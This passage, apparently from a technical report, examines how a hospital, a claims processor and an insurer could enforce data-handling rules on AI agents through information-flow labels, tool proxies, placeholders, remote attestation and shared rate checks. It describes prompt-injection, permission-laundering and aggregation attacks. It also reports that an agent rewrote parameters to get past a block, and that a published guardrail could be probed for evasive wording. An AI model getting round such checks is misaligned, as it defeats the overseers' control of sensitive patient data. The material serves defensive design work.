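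### Rules for combining and removing labels

A label here is a set of restrictions. When the hospital marks file 17 as restricted, the file gets the label {r₁₇}, where r₁₇ stands for "nothing from file 17 may reach the insurer". An unrestricted document has the empty label ∅. If an agent produces an output y from the inputs x₁ to xₖ, the output carries the union of their restrictions:

L(y) = L(x₁) ∪ L(x₂) ∪ … ∪ L(xₖ)

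A report drawn from files 17 and 23 therefore has the label {r₁₇, r₂₃}, and it stays blocked if the hospital approves disclosing only file 17.

Some systems instead list the permitted recipients of each piece of data, and anything made from two pieces may go only to recipients on both lists. *APPA* (2026) gives each piece of data a set of permitted readers R and a trust level t, and combines two pieces as (R ∩ R′, min(t, t′)). If only the hospital and the processor may read file 17, but all three firms may read a price list, then only the hospital and the processor may read a document made from both. The combined document also takes the lower of the two trust levels, so one paragraph from an unknown website lowers the trust level of the whole document.

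Under this rule alone, restrictions would never come off, so the firms also need a short list of events that can remove them. For the record rule, these events are the hospital's approval and the authorised de-identification. If E is the set of restrictions that such events have lifted for a particular output y, its label becomes L(y) − E. Summarising, translating, reformatting or renaming a document does not lift any restrictions.

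Researchers call removing a restriction "declassification". *Agent libOS* (2026) notes that earlier work sorts release policies by what information they release, who may release it, and where and when they may do so. An approval that leaves one of these unspecified can release too much. If the hospital approves "file 17" without naming a version, the approval might also cover test results that a doctor adds the next day. In *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026), a language model may propose what to release, but a small piece of trusted code checks the proposal and releases only a narrow piece of information, such as a time interval or an approval number, to one named destination.

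### The record rule, step by step

Suppose the processor's agent summarises file 17, merges the summary with public data on treatment prices and offers the result to the insurer. The table compares two kinds of label for this case. The local label is a field in each document's header. The signed label is bound to the source, and a separate component carries it forward.

| Step | Local label | Signed label bound to the source |
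|---|---|---|
| The hospital sends file 17 | "Restricted" | {r₁₇}, with the hospital's signature |
| The agent summarises the file in a new format | Blank, because the new document has a new header | {r₁₇} |
| The agent merges the summary with the public table | Blank | {r₁₇} ∪ ∅ = {r₁₇} |
| The agent offers the result to the insurer | The gateway finds no restriction and lets it through | The gateway finds r₁₇ and refuses |
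| The hospital approves this version | Too late | {r₁₇} − {r₁₇} = ∅, and the gateway lets it through |

With the local label, the agent breaks the record rule without tampering with anything. The weaker guard in Abdullah X's experiment also failed because it relied on a label that an ordinary format change could reset.

Signing labels takes more work than the table shows. The hospital can sign its label together with a fingerprint of file 17, a short value computed from the file's contents that changes if they change. That signature can't cover a summary written later, so the processor's labelling component has to sign a new record containing the summary's fingerprint, the fingerprints of its inputs and the combined label. The gateway follows these records back to the hospital's signature, much as it follows a chain of delegations. If someone edits a label or moves it to another document,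 the signature or the fingerprint no longer matches.

An agent could still drop the label, so the gateway has to refuse any document without one. Even the public price table then needs a signed, empty label. The labelling component could also leave file 17 off the list of inputs, and the signature on the record would still be valid because it shows only who made the record.

### What the firms have to supply

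To work across the three firms, labels need a common vocabulary, signatures, a component that passes the labels on, and recipients whose software obeys them.

The labels have to be defined before the agents start work. *SafeFlow* (2026) keeps its list of labels fixed throughout a run, and anyone who adds a new source or destination must first define when the system blocks or releases the data. The three firms would need a similar list and a procedure for changing it.

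The firms can sign with the keys they already exchanged to identify agents. But checking a signature on arrival is of little use if the recipient's software then discards the result. *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems over Wireless Networks* (2026) proposes binding the verified source to the message as a label that stays with the information in the agent's memory and with anything derived from it.

The component that passes labels on usually sits between the agent and its tools, where the agent can't edit it but the processor's engineers can. Unless a shared operator runs the component, it is therefore an application-layer control from the hospital's position, and the hospital would need evidence of what software the processor is running.

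Once the hospital has approved a disclosure "for this claim only", only the insurer's own software can enforce that condition. *Agent libOS* acknowledges that its checks can't control what a recipient does with the data after delivery.

Writing a restriction into the text is a poor substitute for a label. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) uses the term "constraint drift" for when a rule still appears in a prompt or summary but no longer governs what the agents do. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) examines this at handoffs between agents, where an unmet condition can remain in the shared text without any agent treating it as a prerequisite. For example, an agent two handoffs later could treat a note that file 17 is "awaiting hospital approval" as background information.

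### Authority laundered through permitted steps

*ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "permission laundering" for a series of permitted steps that together produce a forbidden result. In its example, an agent reads a salary spreadsheet, fetches industry figures from the web, summarises both and e-mails the summary to a distribution list. The agent is allowed to use all four tools, but the e-mail sends salary data outside the company.

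ChainCaps is a proxy, a program that passes on the agent's tool calls and can block them. It gives every value a budget B, the set of destinations the value may still reach. When a tool t turns inputs x₁ to xₖ into an output y, the budget becomes

B(y) = Pass(t) ∩ B(x₁) ∩ … ∩ B(xₖ)

where Pass(t) is the most that the tool's own description allows. Because an intersection can only shrink a set, no chain of steps can give data a destination that one of its sources lacked. An exception needs a signed token that works once, for one request and one history of the data. The proxy can't observe which parts of its input a model used, so it treats whatever the model writes as derived from everything the model has read.

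Jiang and colleagues tested five models on 56 attacks and 26 ordinary tasks. The attacks succeeded in 25 to 68 per cent of runs without ChainCaps, depending on the model, and in at most 4.8 per cent with it. The models still completed 96 to 100 per cent of the ordinary tasks. Most of the remaining failures involved scripts or shell commands, which moved data to places the proxy could not track.

These results required accurate descriptions of every tool's sources and destinations. In a separate test, ChainCaps blocked every attack when experts wrote the descriptions. With naive descriptions, it blocked 27.3 per cent, and the agents completed only half of the ordinary tasks. Giving the people who wrote the descriptions a checklist was an easy improvement that raised blocking to 90.9 per cent. An error at the source is particularly harmful because, as *Per-Attack Blocking Hides Catalog Vulnerability*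 (2026) points out, later steps generally can't remove the false permission created when someone declares a confidential source public. If the hospital forgets to mark file 17, for example, later steps will pass on an empty label even when they work correctly.

Authority can also grow when one agent asks another for help. *EAIR* (2026) describes a test in which an employee's assistant can search only a public directory and must pass the employee's question to a specialist agent that can read full personnel records. The specialist's reply goes back to the employee. Unless the employee's identity and permissions are sent with the question, the specialist may answer with everything it is allowed to read.

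Tallam (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, treats keeping access rules intact through such a workflow as a problem in its own right. It would remain, Tallam argues, even if nobody could trick agents with hidden instructions. The evidence comes from three faults in one commercial platform, none of which involved an attacker:

- When a gateway failed to tie a user's session to one workspace, it fell back to a wider scope that covered other workspaces too.
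- The platform reported that a user had entered a restricted workspace although the step that applied the restriction had failed.
- Add-on components could present valid credentials although nobody had verified the software inside them.

Three cases from one system can't show how common such faults are, and Tallam works for Kamiwaza, an AI company. But the first two could easily happen in the claims chain. If the labelling service went down and the gateway let files through to avoid a backlog, the record rule would fail while nobody was checking it.

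Tallam also distinguishes between checking authority when a workflow starts, at each access to data and before delivery. The record rule needs a check just before delivery, because the hospital may have withdrawn an approval since the agent wrote the summary.

### Matching outgoing data with known sources

Unlike ChainCaps, *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) records what the agent has read and searches outgoing data for copies. The paper illustrates the problem with a maintenance task whose instructions tell an agent to read a "deployment check" value from a file and put it in a public internet address record. The value is really a password, and whoever controls the address can read it there.

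AGATE runs in the harness, the program that carries out the agent's actions, and applies three checks without using a language model:

- The authorisation check looks for permission from the operator or a genuine approval by the user. An approval covers one exact set of parameters and by default expires after 30 minutes or three uses. If the agent changes the recipient, it needs a new one.
- The data check compares outgoing fields with what the agent has read. AGATE stores fingerprints of 12-character stretches of text, together with their source.
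- The last check looks for known dangerous commands, such as one that wipes logs.

Text can never create an approval. In one test, a file in the agent's memory contained a claim that the user had approved certain refunds indefinitely. With no tools authorised in advance, AGATE refused the refund request because no approval event supported the claim. The gateway in the claims chain should likewise ignore a statement in file 17 that the hospital has agreed to the file's disclosure.

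Zhang and colleagues ran 12 business scenarios, with simulated tools, under different permissions. When the operator had authorised 22 tools in advance, 23 of AGATE's 28 refusals came from the data check. When the operator had authorised none, 11 of 19 came from the authorisation check. These counts don't show how many attacks were prevented, but they suggest that AGATE relies mostly on the data check when permissions are broad.

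That check was fairly easy to get past. In a scenario about deleting e-mails, AGATE blocked the agent's request because it contained text from an untrusted source. The agent rewrote the parameters, and the same deletion went through.

The data check also blocked legitimate work, with eight refusals across six of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios. Five refusals occurred because the agent was reusing content as its task required, two occurred because AGATE matched files by name alone, and one correctly applied the configured rule. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how many tasks failed as a result.

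The experiments don't clearly show how much AGATE reduces harm. Agents made the targeted call in all 12 business scenarios on OpenCode, where AGATE could only record its findings, and in two on DeepSeek Harness, where it could block calls. One of those two calls was legitimate. But the harnesses differ in other ways, and the instruction carrying the scenario's content never reached the agents on DeepSeek Harness in those rounds. The paper doesn't attribute the difference to AGATE. Its tests also don't establish that AGATE was decoding disguised text before matching it, or that its protected store of sources, which newer data can't push out, was active.

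The size of AGATE's fingerprint store would matter to a busy processor. AGATE keeps 20,000 text fingerprints, at most 512 from any one source, and deletes the oldest when the store is full. If every file used all 512, the fortieth file would cause the first file's fingerprints to start being deleted.

### Paraphrase, translation and inference

A label that a component passes on survives paraphrase and translation because it doesn't depend on wording, but the component must observe every step. If an employee of the processor reads the summary and types its substance into a new claim, that claim starts with an empty label.

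Matching content can catch a copy that arrives by an unobserved route, but it depends on wording. For example, "Admitted on 3 March with a ruptured spleen" and "arrived in early spring after splenic trauma" have no 12-character stretch in common, and a translation would share even less.

A language model could compare meanings instead. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) uses one, arguing that pattern searches miss paraphrases and that numerical measures of similarity fail on short or restructured text. The decision then depends on the model's judgement, which can be wrong. *SafeFlow* lets a model point out evidence but never authorise a release by itself. This seems safer for the claims chain. A model can add a restriction that appears to be missing, but only an approval or an authorised de-identification can remove one.

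Inference is harder to control, because the union rule assumes that restricted facts come from restricted inputs. A de-identified file and the insurer's list of hospital stays can each have an empty label, so their combination does too (∅ ∪ ∅ = ∅), even though together they may identify a patient. Tallam calls this aggregation inference and considers it unsolved in general. The paper cites an attack that split legitimate requests into subtasks that were each harmless but together broke a security policy. It succeeded 71 per cent of the time across 14 business scenarios. The firms can forbid combinations they know are dangerous, such as an exact admission date with a rare procedure, but they have to think of each one in advance. Labels on single outputs also miss leaks that appear only when an auditor compares runs.

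### When nothing may be shared any more

Labels can also spread too far. Suppose one file in ten is restricted and the processor's agent keeps everything it reads in one continuous context. The probability that none of the first n files it reads is restricted is 0.9ⁿ, which is 48 per cent for 7 files, 12 per cent for 20 and 1.5 per cent for 40. Once the agent reads a restricted file, everything it writes afterwards carries a restriction, including claims unrelated to that file. Researchers call this label creep. Staff who have to approve dozens of harmless claims a day will probably stop reading them.

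Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated how the arrangement of agents affects label creep. The simulation had two levels of sensitivity, no language models and no way to remove a label. With five agents and 20 tool calls, four of them sensitive, the share of calls affected by the sensitive label was about 5 percentage points higher when messages went through a central agent than when agents communicated directly, because the central agent picked up the label from sensitive messages it passed on.

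Spreading the work over more agents reduced creep, as did giving the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents. But adding agents can create many more connections to monitor. If every agent can contact every other, 5 agents have 10 connections and 20 have 190. None of these changes prevented creep entirely, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need a safe way to remove labels.

The simplest remedy for the processor is to start each file with an empty context. In ChainCaps, resetting the context's label between tasks cut unnecessary blocks in difficult harmless scenarios from 45 to 20 per cent. Resetting the label is safe only if the agent's memory is empty, because otherwise the data stays without its label. Labelling individual passages would be more precise, but *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that a model processes its whole context as one stream,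 which doesn't show which parts belong together. *Agent libOS* describes another method, which works out which inputs influenced an answer and has the model write it again from those alone, so that the new answer needs only their labels.

### Withholding the data instead

The hospital avoids many of these difficulties if the processor's agent handles only placeholders and never receives the sensitive values.

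*SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) describes such a system with the example of an invoice. A gateway stores the invoice and gives the agent a reference, INV_42, with a short summary of the vendor, amount and due date. The agent proposes sending INV_42 to an approver. A policy program approves that exact request, and a separate executor retrieves the invoice and sends it. If the agent changes the recipient after approval, the executor refuses to send the invoice.

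In a test of leaks through final answers and messages between agents, SecureClaw reduced the share of cases with a leak from 94.0 to 3.2 per cent. In another benchmark, it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed, from 70.1 to 60.8 per cent. The summary also releases data. Ma and Schmid limit it to eight fields or items per container and 512 characters per text field, and they replace details such as account numbers with tokens, but whatever remains can still leak.

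An agent can do some work without seeing the values. In *AOHP* (2026), a trusted program can compare, check or format hidden values for the agent, and it returns another placeholder if the result is sensitive. The processor's agent could use this to confirm that the date of birth on a claim matches the one in the file without reading either date.

The service that holds the real values becomes an attractive target. *BodhiPromptShield* (2026) lists several remaining risks. An attacker could read part of the table of real values or use a stolen credential to access the originals. If a patient keeps the same placeholder across tasks, an observer can link that patient's records without learning the patient's name.

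The main advantage of placeholders for the hospital is that they depend less on the processor's cooperation. If the hospital or a shared operator holds the real values, an engineer at the processor who switches off the labelling component still can't obtain a patient's name. This works well for names, addresses and account numbers, which the agent only has to pass on, but badly for clinical notes. The agent has to read the notes to choose the right procedure codes, and they may identify a patient with a rare disease even without a name. The hospital can withhold the identifying values and label the notes, but the labels still depend on a component that runs on the processor's machines.

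## Proving to another organisation what software is running

The hospital still has only the processor's claim that it is running the agreed outgoing-content filter and the labelling component. Remote attestation offers better evidence. Hardware in the processor's machine makes and signs a record of the software the machine loaded, and an outsider can check the signature.

The hardware is usually a trusted execution environment, a processor feature that isolates a program from the machine's operator and can attest to the software it loaded. Some protect a single program, while others, such as AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX, protect a whole virtual machine, so a firm can move its existing software in without restructuring it. The operator's engineers can still switch the virtual machine off, but the hardware should stop them from reading or changing its memory.

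### The parties to the check

*RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes the roles in remote attestation. It comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. One of its examples is a healthcare system that sends patient records only to machines known to be in a good state.

| Role | In the claims chain | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | The processor's machine | Produces signed evidence about its own software |
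| Endorser | The chip maker | Vouches that the machine's signing key belongs to genuine hardware |
| Reference value provider | Whoever builds the agreed filter | Supplies the fingerprint that the correct software should have |
| Verifier | An operator that the three firms appoint | Checks the evidence and issues a result |
| Relying party | The insurer or the hospital | Decides what to allow on the strength of the result |

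RFC 9334 defines these roles but no message formats, and the IETF published it as an informational document, not a standard. A contract clause requiring "compliance with RFC 9334" would therefore specify very little. The firms also have to name the verifier, the acceptable hardware, the reference values and the maximum age of evidence.

The result can reach the relying party by two routes. In the passport model, the processor's machine sends its evidence to the verifier, receives a signed result and shows it to both partners. In the background-check model, the machine sends its evidence to the insurer, which forwards it to the verifier. The passport model needs fewer checks, but a stored result is older each time it is reused. The background-check model can reveal details of the machine to more parties, and Birkholz and colleagues warn that knowing a machine's firmware version can help an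 attacker. Under either model, the processor shouldn't run the verifier, because its partners would then have to trust its own claims again.

### One exchange for the filter rule

Suppose the insurer accepts a claim only if it carries a code made with a submission key, and gives that key only to machines that have proved they run the agreed filter. The exchange with the processor's machine has six steps:

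1. The insurer sends a nonce, a random number that it uses only once.
2. The machine retrieves its measurement m, a hash of the protected environment's initial contents, which include the agent program and the filter. The hardware computed m when the environment started, and changing one line of the filter would have changed it.
3. The agent program creates a pair of keys and keeps the private key inside the environment. It asks the hardware for a report containing d = Hash(nonce, public key).
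4. The hardware signs m and d with a key that the chip maker has certified.
5. The verifier checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate, recomputes d, and looks for m in the agreed list of reference values.
6. If everything matches, the insurer encrypts the submission key with the machine's public key and sends it. Only the program that holds the private key can read it.

The primer *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) explains that such a report combines the measurement with data that the protected program chooses to include. For this exchange, that data must include the nonce, or the processor could replay a report made last month, before someone removed the filter. It must also include the public key, because otherwise an unfiltered machine could forward the insurer's nonce to a properly configured one and present that machine's report as its own. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS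 Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) describes this requirement as binding the evidence to the endpoint that receives the data.

The exchange covers only one machine, but the filter rule applies to every agent that handles patient files. The processor could attest one agent and run another on the same files without the filter. The hospital can prevent this by encrypting the files and releasing the decryption key only through the same exchange, so that an agent on an unattested machine can't read them.

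Every update to the filter changes m, so the firms must add the new value to the list of reference values before the processor installs the update, and later remove the old one. They also need to know what code each value represents, which they cannot tell from the hash alone. The surest method is for each firm to rebuild the software from its source and confirm that it gets the same hash, but this works only if the build is reproducible. The IETF's format for exchanging reference values was still a draft in early 2026, according to its list of *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*.

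*Attestable Audit* (2026) describes an arrangement in Confidential Containers that could reduce this work. The launch report covers a fixed base system and identifies a policy, which a program inside the virtual machine enforces. If the policy named the permitted version of the filter, the firms could approve a new policy for each update without changing the base system's measurement.

### From loaded code to a safe outcome

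A valid report is easy to over-read. The hospital might want to establish any of four claims, each stronger than the one before.

| Claim | Does attestation support it? |
|---|---|
| The machine loaded this code | Yes, if the hardware is sound and the firms know what the measurement stands for |
| This filter ran on this message | Yes, if the measured code ties the message to the evidence |
| The filter's decision was binding | Only for routes that the measured code controls |
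| The outcome was safe | No |

Proof that a program loaded a filter does not show that the filter checked a particular message. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that ties the proof to individual responses from agents running on the OpenClaw framework. An open-source wrapper program contains the guardrail and handles everything that enters or leaves the agent. The hardware measures the wrapper, which then loads the developer's private agent. For each request x and response r, the wrapper puts d = Hash(x, r) into the signed report. Anyone with the request, the response and the public code can confirm that this code produced the response, and can check in the code that the guardrail runs first. In simulated attacks, verification caught all 10 changes to the guardrail's code and all 200 changes to reports or responses.

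The filter's decision is binding only if the measured code blocks every message the filter rejects and the agent has no other way to send messages. Jin and colleagues warn that the private agent, which the hardware doesn't measure, might bypass the guardrail if it could run commands inside the environment. They suggest limiting the agent to prompts and other material that can't execute. Measurement can't stop a clerk from e-mailing the same summary from a laptop, so the insurer also has to refuse material that arrives without proof, for instance at a gateway.

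In the tests, one guardrail, Llama Guard 3, caught 54 per cent of unsafe content, and 41 per cent of the items it flagged as unsafe were harmless. Each of its mistakes could still have carried a valid proof. The scheme also requires the guardrail's code to be published, which lets a dishonest developer search privately for wording that gets past it. Jin and colleagues therefore say that nobody should advertise the proof as a proof of safety.

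The system ran on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. In one test, moving it into the protected environment increased the average response time from 2.05 to 2.83 seconds. Across all the measured tasks, the slowdown was 25 to 38 per cent, though these percentages are rough because response times varied widely between requests. Generating a report took another 98 milliseconds and checking it took 5. The protected machine cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times the $0.0104 for an ordinary one, but only about $138 for a 30-day month.

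At two requests a second, producing a hardware report for every message would take up about a fifth of each second. With the submission key, the hardware has to produce a report only when the insurer renews the key, perhaps once an hour. If the measured program uses the key only on claims that have passed the filter, each code computed with it is evidence that the filter ran on that claim. Computing a code takes well under a millisecond.

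### When the model runs somewhere else

In Jin and colleagues' experiments, the agent used GPT-5.1 and the content guardrail used Llama Guard 3, both through outside services, so neither model ran on the attested machine. Many agents are built this way because the largest models run only on their providers' servers. The measured program can call a fixed address and check the service's certificate to confirm that it reached the right company, but it can't show which model answered or whether the provider has changed the model.

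Which model the agent uses matters much less than which model the filter uses. The filter rule has to hold whatever the agent writes, so the insurer doesn't need to know which model wrote it. But if the filter sends each message to an outside model and follows its answer, attestation proves only that the program sent the message and followed the answer. The processor can avoid relying on an outside model by building the filter from conventional rules or a small model that runs inside the protected environment. Either may judge messages less well than a large model, but the partners can use its hash to specify the exact version.

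Using a model hosted by an outside provider also weakens the protection of the data. When the agent includes a patient file in a request to the provider, the file leaves the environment that protects it from the processor's engineers. The hospital should therefore treat the provider as another recipient of the file, unless the provider can attest the software on its own servers.

### Apple's public log

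Apple's Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024, is a large service of that kind. It handles requests that are too demanding for the models on Apple's phones and computers. In *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple promises that no one but the user, not even Apple, can access personal data sent to the service. The design also gives Apple's staff no privileged access that could bypass the protections, even during a serious outage, and no way to add such access while a server is running.

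In Apple's Private Cloud Compute, the user's device checks what software a server is running. Apple records its software releases in a public log that can be added to but not altered. Apple says that devices will send data only to servers that can attest to running software in this log (quoted in Willison, 2024). Outsiders can use the tools described in Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* to check the log's consistency, download the program files for each release and start a release on a Mac.

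The log prevents Apple from quietly running special software for one targeted user, because devices would refuse a release that wasn't listed. But a release can be listed without anyone having examined it. According to Apple's announcement, as reproduced on ComputerBase, up to 90 days can pass between a release's entry in the log and its publication. A harmful release could therefore run for weeks before outsiders had the files to find the problem, although the log would preserve the evidence.

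In June 2026, Apple announced that the service would also run on Google's servers, using Intel processors, NVIDIA graphics chips and Google's Titan security chip. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a new ledger of every piece of Google hardware in the service. For components that could leak user data, the attestation relies on at least two roots of trust (components a verifier has to trust without further proof) from independent vendors. InfoQ (2026) points out that an attacker who compromised only one of Intel, NVIDIA or Google would therefore not break the chain of verification. Not all of these protections were in place at the announcement. Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* (2026) reported that Apple would add them gradually during a summer preview.

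The three firms could keep a similar but much smaller log for the filter. Each would hold a copy, and the insurer would release its submission key only to machines running a listed version. The hospital would then notice if a version it had never approved appeared in the log. The firms would first have to agree on who may add an entry. Apple's task is simpler in this respect because it writes both the server software and the software on the devices that check it.

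### Checking the prompt, the tools and the model

The hospital may also want evidence about the agent itself, for instance that the processor hasn't shortened the agreed prompt since the last audit. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) proposes a check. The agent's identity token lists its approved model and tools, along with a hash of its system prompt (the standing instructions from its developer). Each request carries a signed report of the agent's current setup, and the receiving organisation compares the report with the token.

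In simulations of 14 attacks on agents that handle student records, using five models, 43 per cent of attempts failed with no defences and 84 per cent failed with identity, configuration and permission checks together. For the 11 attacks tested in the same way throughout, the figures were 40 and 80 per cent. Once the configuration checks were on, every attempt involving a swapped model, a tampered tool or an altered prompt failed. Before that, swapping the model had always worked, because the substitute did the job and nothing looked wrong. Instructions hidden in the agent's data remained as effective as before, because they don't change the configuration.

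All the checks together took about 174 microseconds per request in Nguyen and Husain's simulation. This isn't directly comparable with the 98 milliseconds that Jin and colleagues needed for one report, because the simulation compared values inside a single program, without signed reports or special hardware. When a request crossed between organisations, the monitor was designed to check the receiving organisation's own agent, not the caller's. The software Nguyen and Husain released does check the caller, but the experiments didn't use it.

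In that software, the caller's own machine writes the report. Nguyen and Husain acknowledge that a compromised machine can falsify it. A processor that wanted to hide a change could do the same. The scheme therefore suits partners who worry about careless updates, or about an intruder who can alter the agent but not the machine. Guarding against a dishonest partner would require including the prompt and the tool list in a hardware measurement.

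### After the program has started

A launch measurement goes out of date. The nonce in the filter exchange proves that the hardware signed the report recently, but m may describe a program that started three weeks ago. If an engineer has since loaded an extra script that copies outgoing files, m does not change.

Operating systems can record such additions. *Attestable Audit* names Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture as the usual tool in protected virtual machines. It can take the hash h of a file before the system uses it and add the hash to a register R that the machine can extend but not rewrite:

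R_new = Hash(R_old, h)

The final value depends on every file in the sequence, so nobody can remove the script from the record. Intel TDX provides five measurement registers for its reports. Four of them can change while the machine runs, according to *They don't care about this* (2026), a study of whether outsiders can rebuild such software. The verifier then needs the list of files as well as the register, and has to recognise every file on the list.

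A record of files does not show an attack that changes a program already in memory. *Extending Layered Attestation into ARM Application Run-Times* (Joia Neto, Chinea Perez and colleagues, 2026) addresses this using recent ARM processors, which can give different parts of one program different access to its memory. A small measured component starts first, blocks the rest of the program from accessing its memory, and then loads the rest. It can keep recording which parts of the code run, and in what order, even after an attacker has taken over the rest of the program. In the claims chain, such a record could show whether the program had called the filter before it sent a file. Because the component runs inside the program, it had about a tenth of the overhead of a separate process in one use, and about a fiftieth in another where it took measurements very often. The design assumes that the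 hardware and the core of the operating system are sound, and it targets phones and similar devices more than servers.

Neither method detects malicious instructions hidden in a patient's file, because such instructions change no code. To address this, *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) presents AEGIS, a system that attests the behaviour of agents on the shared supercomputers that scientists use. Each agent gets a profile of permitted files, network addresses, tools and data volumes. A monitor on each machine observes the agent's requests to the operating system and sends signed evidence to a central verifier, which can have the agent slowed, suspended or terminated. The verifier also compares activity across agents, for example to detect when one writes to a shared location and another reads from it.

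With reports every second, AEGIS detected all four kinds of attack that Li and colleagues implemented, and the median delay was less than a second. The profiles alone detected 75 per cent of attacks, and detecting the rest required a list of known attack patterns. In the claims chain, a one-second delay could be too long to stop a single file. AEGIS also depends on the defender administering the cluster, but the processor administers its own machines and could tamper with the monitor. The hospital could rely on the monitor's evidence only if the monitor itself ran in an attested environment.

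### Cheaper evidence

Reid and colleagues use "attestation" more broadly, for any verifiable claim about an agent, provided a partner can use the claim without taking the issuer's word for it. Several kinds of evidence cost less than special hardware, but most only partly meet this definition.

| Evidence | What the hospital gains | How it can still mislead | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed statement | A named party to hold responsible | The statement is false | Almost nothing |
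| Signed tool descriptions | Tools whose descriptions match an approved copy | A tool has effects that its output doesn't reveal | Maintaining the approved copy |
| Third-party audit | An independent opinion on systems and procedures | The processor changes something after the audit | Fees and staff time |
| Hardware attestation | Evidence of the software a machine loaded | The hardware is broken, or the approved filter makes mistakes | Slower responses and larger machines |

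If the processor signs a statement each morning that its filter is on, the hospital can use that statement in a later dispute. A signed statement may be enough where a lie would be easy to discover and would have serious consequences for the processor. It is weak evidence for the filter rule, because the hospital has little chance of finding out whether the filter was on.

Signed tool descriptions address a narrower problem, which is that an attacker could alter what an agent's tools are said to do. Tools often come with a structured description, called a contract, that states what the tool needs, what it produces, how risky it is and what authorisation it requires. One safety program reads these contracts and shows the agent a dangerous tool only if the task needs it and the agent has authorisation. An agent asked to summarise an e-mail never receives the tool for sending e-mails, so hidden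 instructions can't make it send one. *The Gate Is Only as Honest as Its Contracts* (Iyer and Suresh Babu, 2026) examined the effect of altering the contracts. Relabelling the sending tool as low-risk failed because the task still didn't need it. Falsely stating that the tool produces the summary succeeded because sending then appeared to be the shortest route to the goal.

Their defence, ContractGuard, rejects contracts without a trusted signature, compares the important entries with a trusted copy, and discards any run-time effect that the contract didn't declare. All three checks are necessary, since a trusted signer's contract may claim too much, and a tool with an accurate contract may still misbehave when it runs. With all three, no attack in the benchmark succeeded, even when Iyer and Suresh Babu tried every alteration their attacker model allowed. The result depends on the trusted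 copy being correct. The benchmark was also symbolic and didn't include irreversible effects in the outside world, so it may not cover a registry tool that secretly copies each query elsewhere.

An audit can cover people and procedures, which measurements of software cannot. Apple uses both audits and measurements. Ernst & Young examined Apple's *Management's Report of Its Assertions on the Effectiveness of Its Controls* (2026), which covers the system for provisioning Private Cloud Compute in the year to 30 April 2026. Provisioning prepares servers for use, and a machine that an insider tampered with at that stage might produce convincing but false evidence for years. But a yearly audit would probably miss a filter that the processor switched off for a week. The hospital could reasonably ask for an audit of how the processor manages its keys and updates, and use hardware attestation to check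 the filter from day to day.

### What each root of trust assumes

If the root of trust is an Intel or AMD processor, the verifier assumes that the maker designed the protection correctly, installed the signing keys without leaking them, and certified only genuine chips. Jin and colleagues used Nitro Enclaves and trusted Amazon to measure the code correctly and protect the keys, so the company hosting the machine also vouched for it. If the report comes from ordinary software, as in Nguyen and Husain's package, the verifier has to trust whoever administers the machine.

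Only a few companies offer suitable hardware. AMD, Intel, Arm and Hygon support protected virtual machines, and NVIDIA offers similar protection for graphics chips. Anyone who stole a maker's certification key could sign reports for machines that don't exist, and every verifier that trusted the maker would accept them. Researchers have repeatedly found weaknesses in this kind of hardware, some of which exposed protected data or allowed forged reports, so verifiers have to reject outdated versions and sometimes stop trusting a product altogether. Requiring evidence from two independent vendors, as Apple does, limits the damage from one failure, but a fault in either vendor's evidence then stops legitimate work.

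Someone with physical possession of a machine can attempt attacks that a remote intruder can't. Birkholz and colleagues note that a verifier may therefore accept only particular machines, rather than every genuine chip from a given maker. If the processor keeps its machines in its own server room, the party being checked has both physical access to them and a motive to tamper. The hospital could instead require the processor to rent protected machines from a cloud company. The hospital would then rely on the cloud company's staff as well as the chip maker, but those staff would gain much less than the processor from letting an unfiltered claim through.

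## Placing shared checks in the path of actions

With attestation, the hospital could confirm that the processor's agent runs a program that counts its registry calls correctly. The firms could still break the rate rule together, because each program counts only its own firm's calls. They need a check that runs after an agent proposes an action and before the action takes effect, using state that no single participant holds. For the rate rule, that state is the total number of calls all three firms have made this hour.

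When an agent proposes an action, the check looks up the shared state and then permits the action, refuses it, or holds it until someone decides. If it permits the action, it has to update the state in the same step. Suppose the limit is 300 calls, the count is 299, and two calls arrive together. A check that reads the count first and updates it later may permit both, bringing the count to 301.

### Three places for the check

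The firms could send all their agents' registry calls through a central gateway. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a gateway that one company uses to reach AI models from several vendors. It applies budgets to people and programs, and per-minute limits to protect the quotas they share. Someone who has used up the budget for one family of models can still use the others. A gateway in the claims chain should likewise block the 301st registry call but still let claims through. With a central gateway, the firms can change a rule in one place and apply a limit across several services. However, every request takes a longer route, and the operator learns who is calling what.

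The registry could instead check calls itself. This check is the hardest to avoid because every call has to reach the registry, whatever its route. But each service has information only about its own traffic, and its owner has to agree to install the check.

Each firm could also hold an allowance that its programs draw on without requesting approval. This is fast and discloses little, but it works only for rules about quantities, so it can't be used to check whether a file has been de-identified.

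Wherever the check sits, it has to apply the limit to the registry as a whole, not to each agent. *Agent Control Protocol* (2026) reports a test of a control that blocks an agent after three refusals. With 1,000 agent identities, an attacker could make 3,000 risky requests before the control blocked every identity. A per-agent limit on registry calls would have a similar gap, because a firm could make more calls in total by running more agents.

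### Allowances that can move

Splitting the 300 calls into fixed shares complies with the rate rule but wastes some of the calls. *Global Coherence* (2026), a paper about teams of AI agents, notes that under such quotas no agent can borrow another's unused share.

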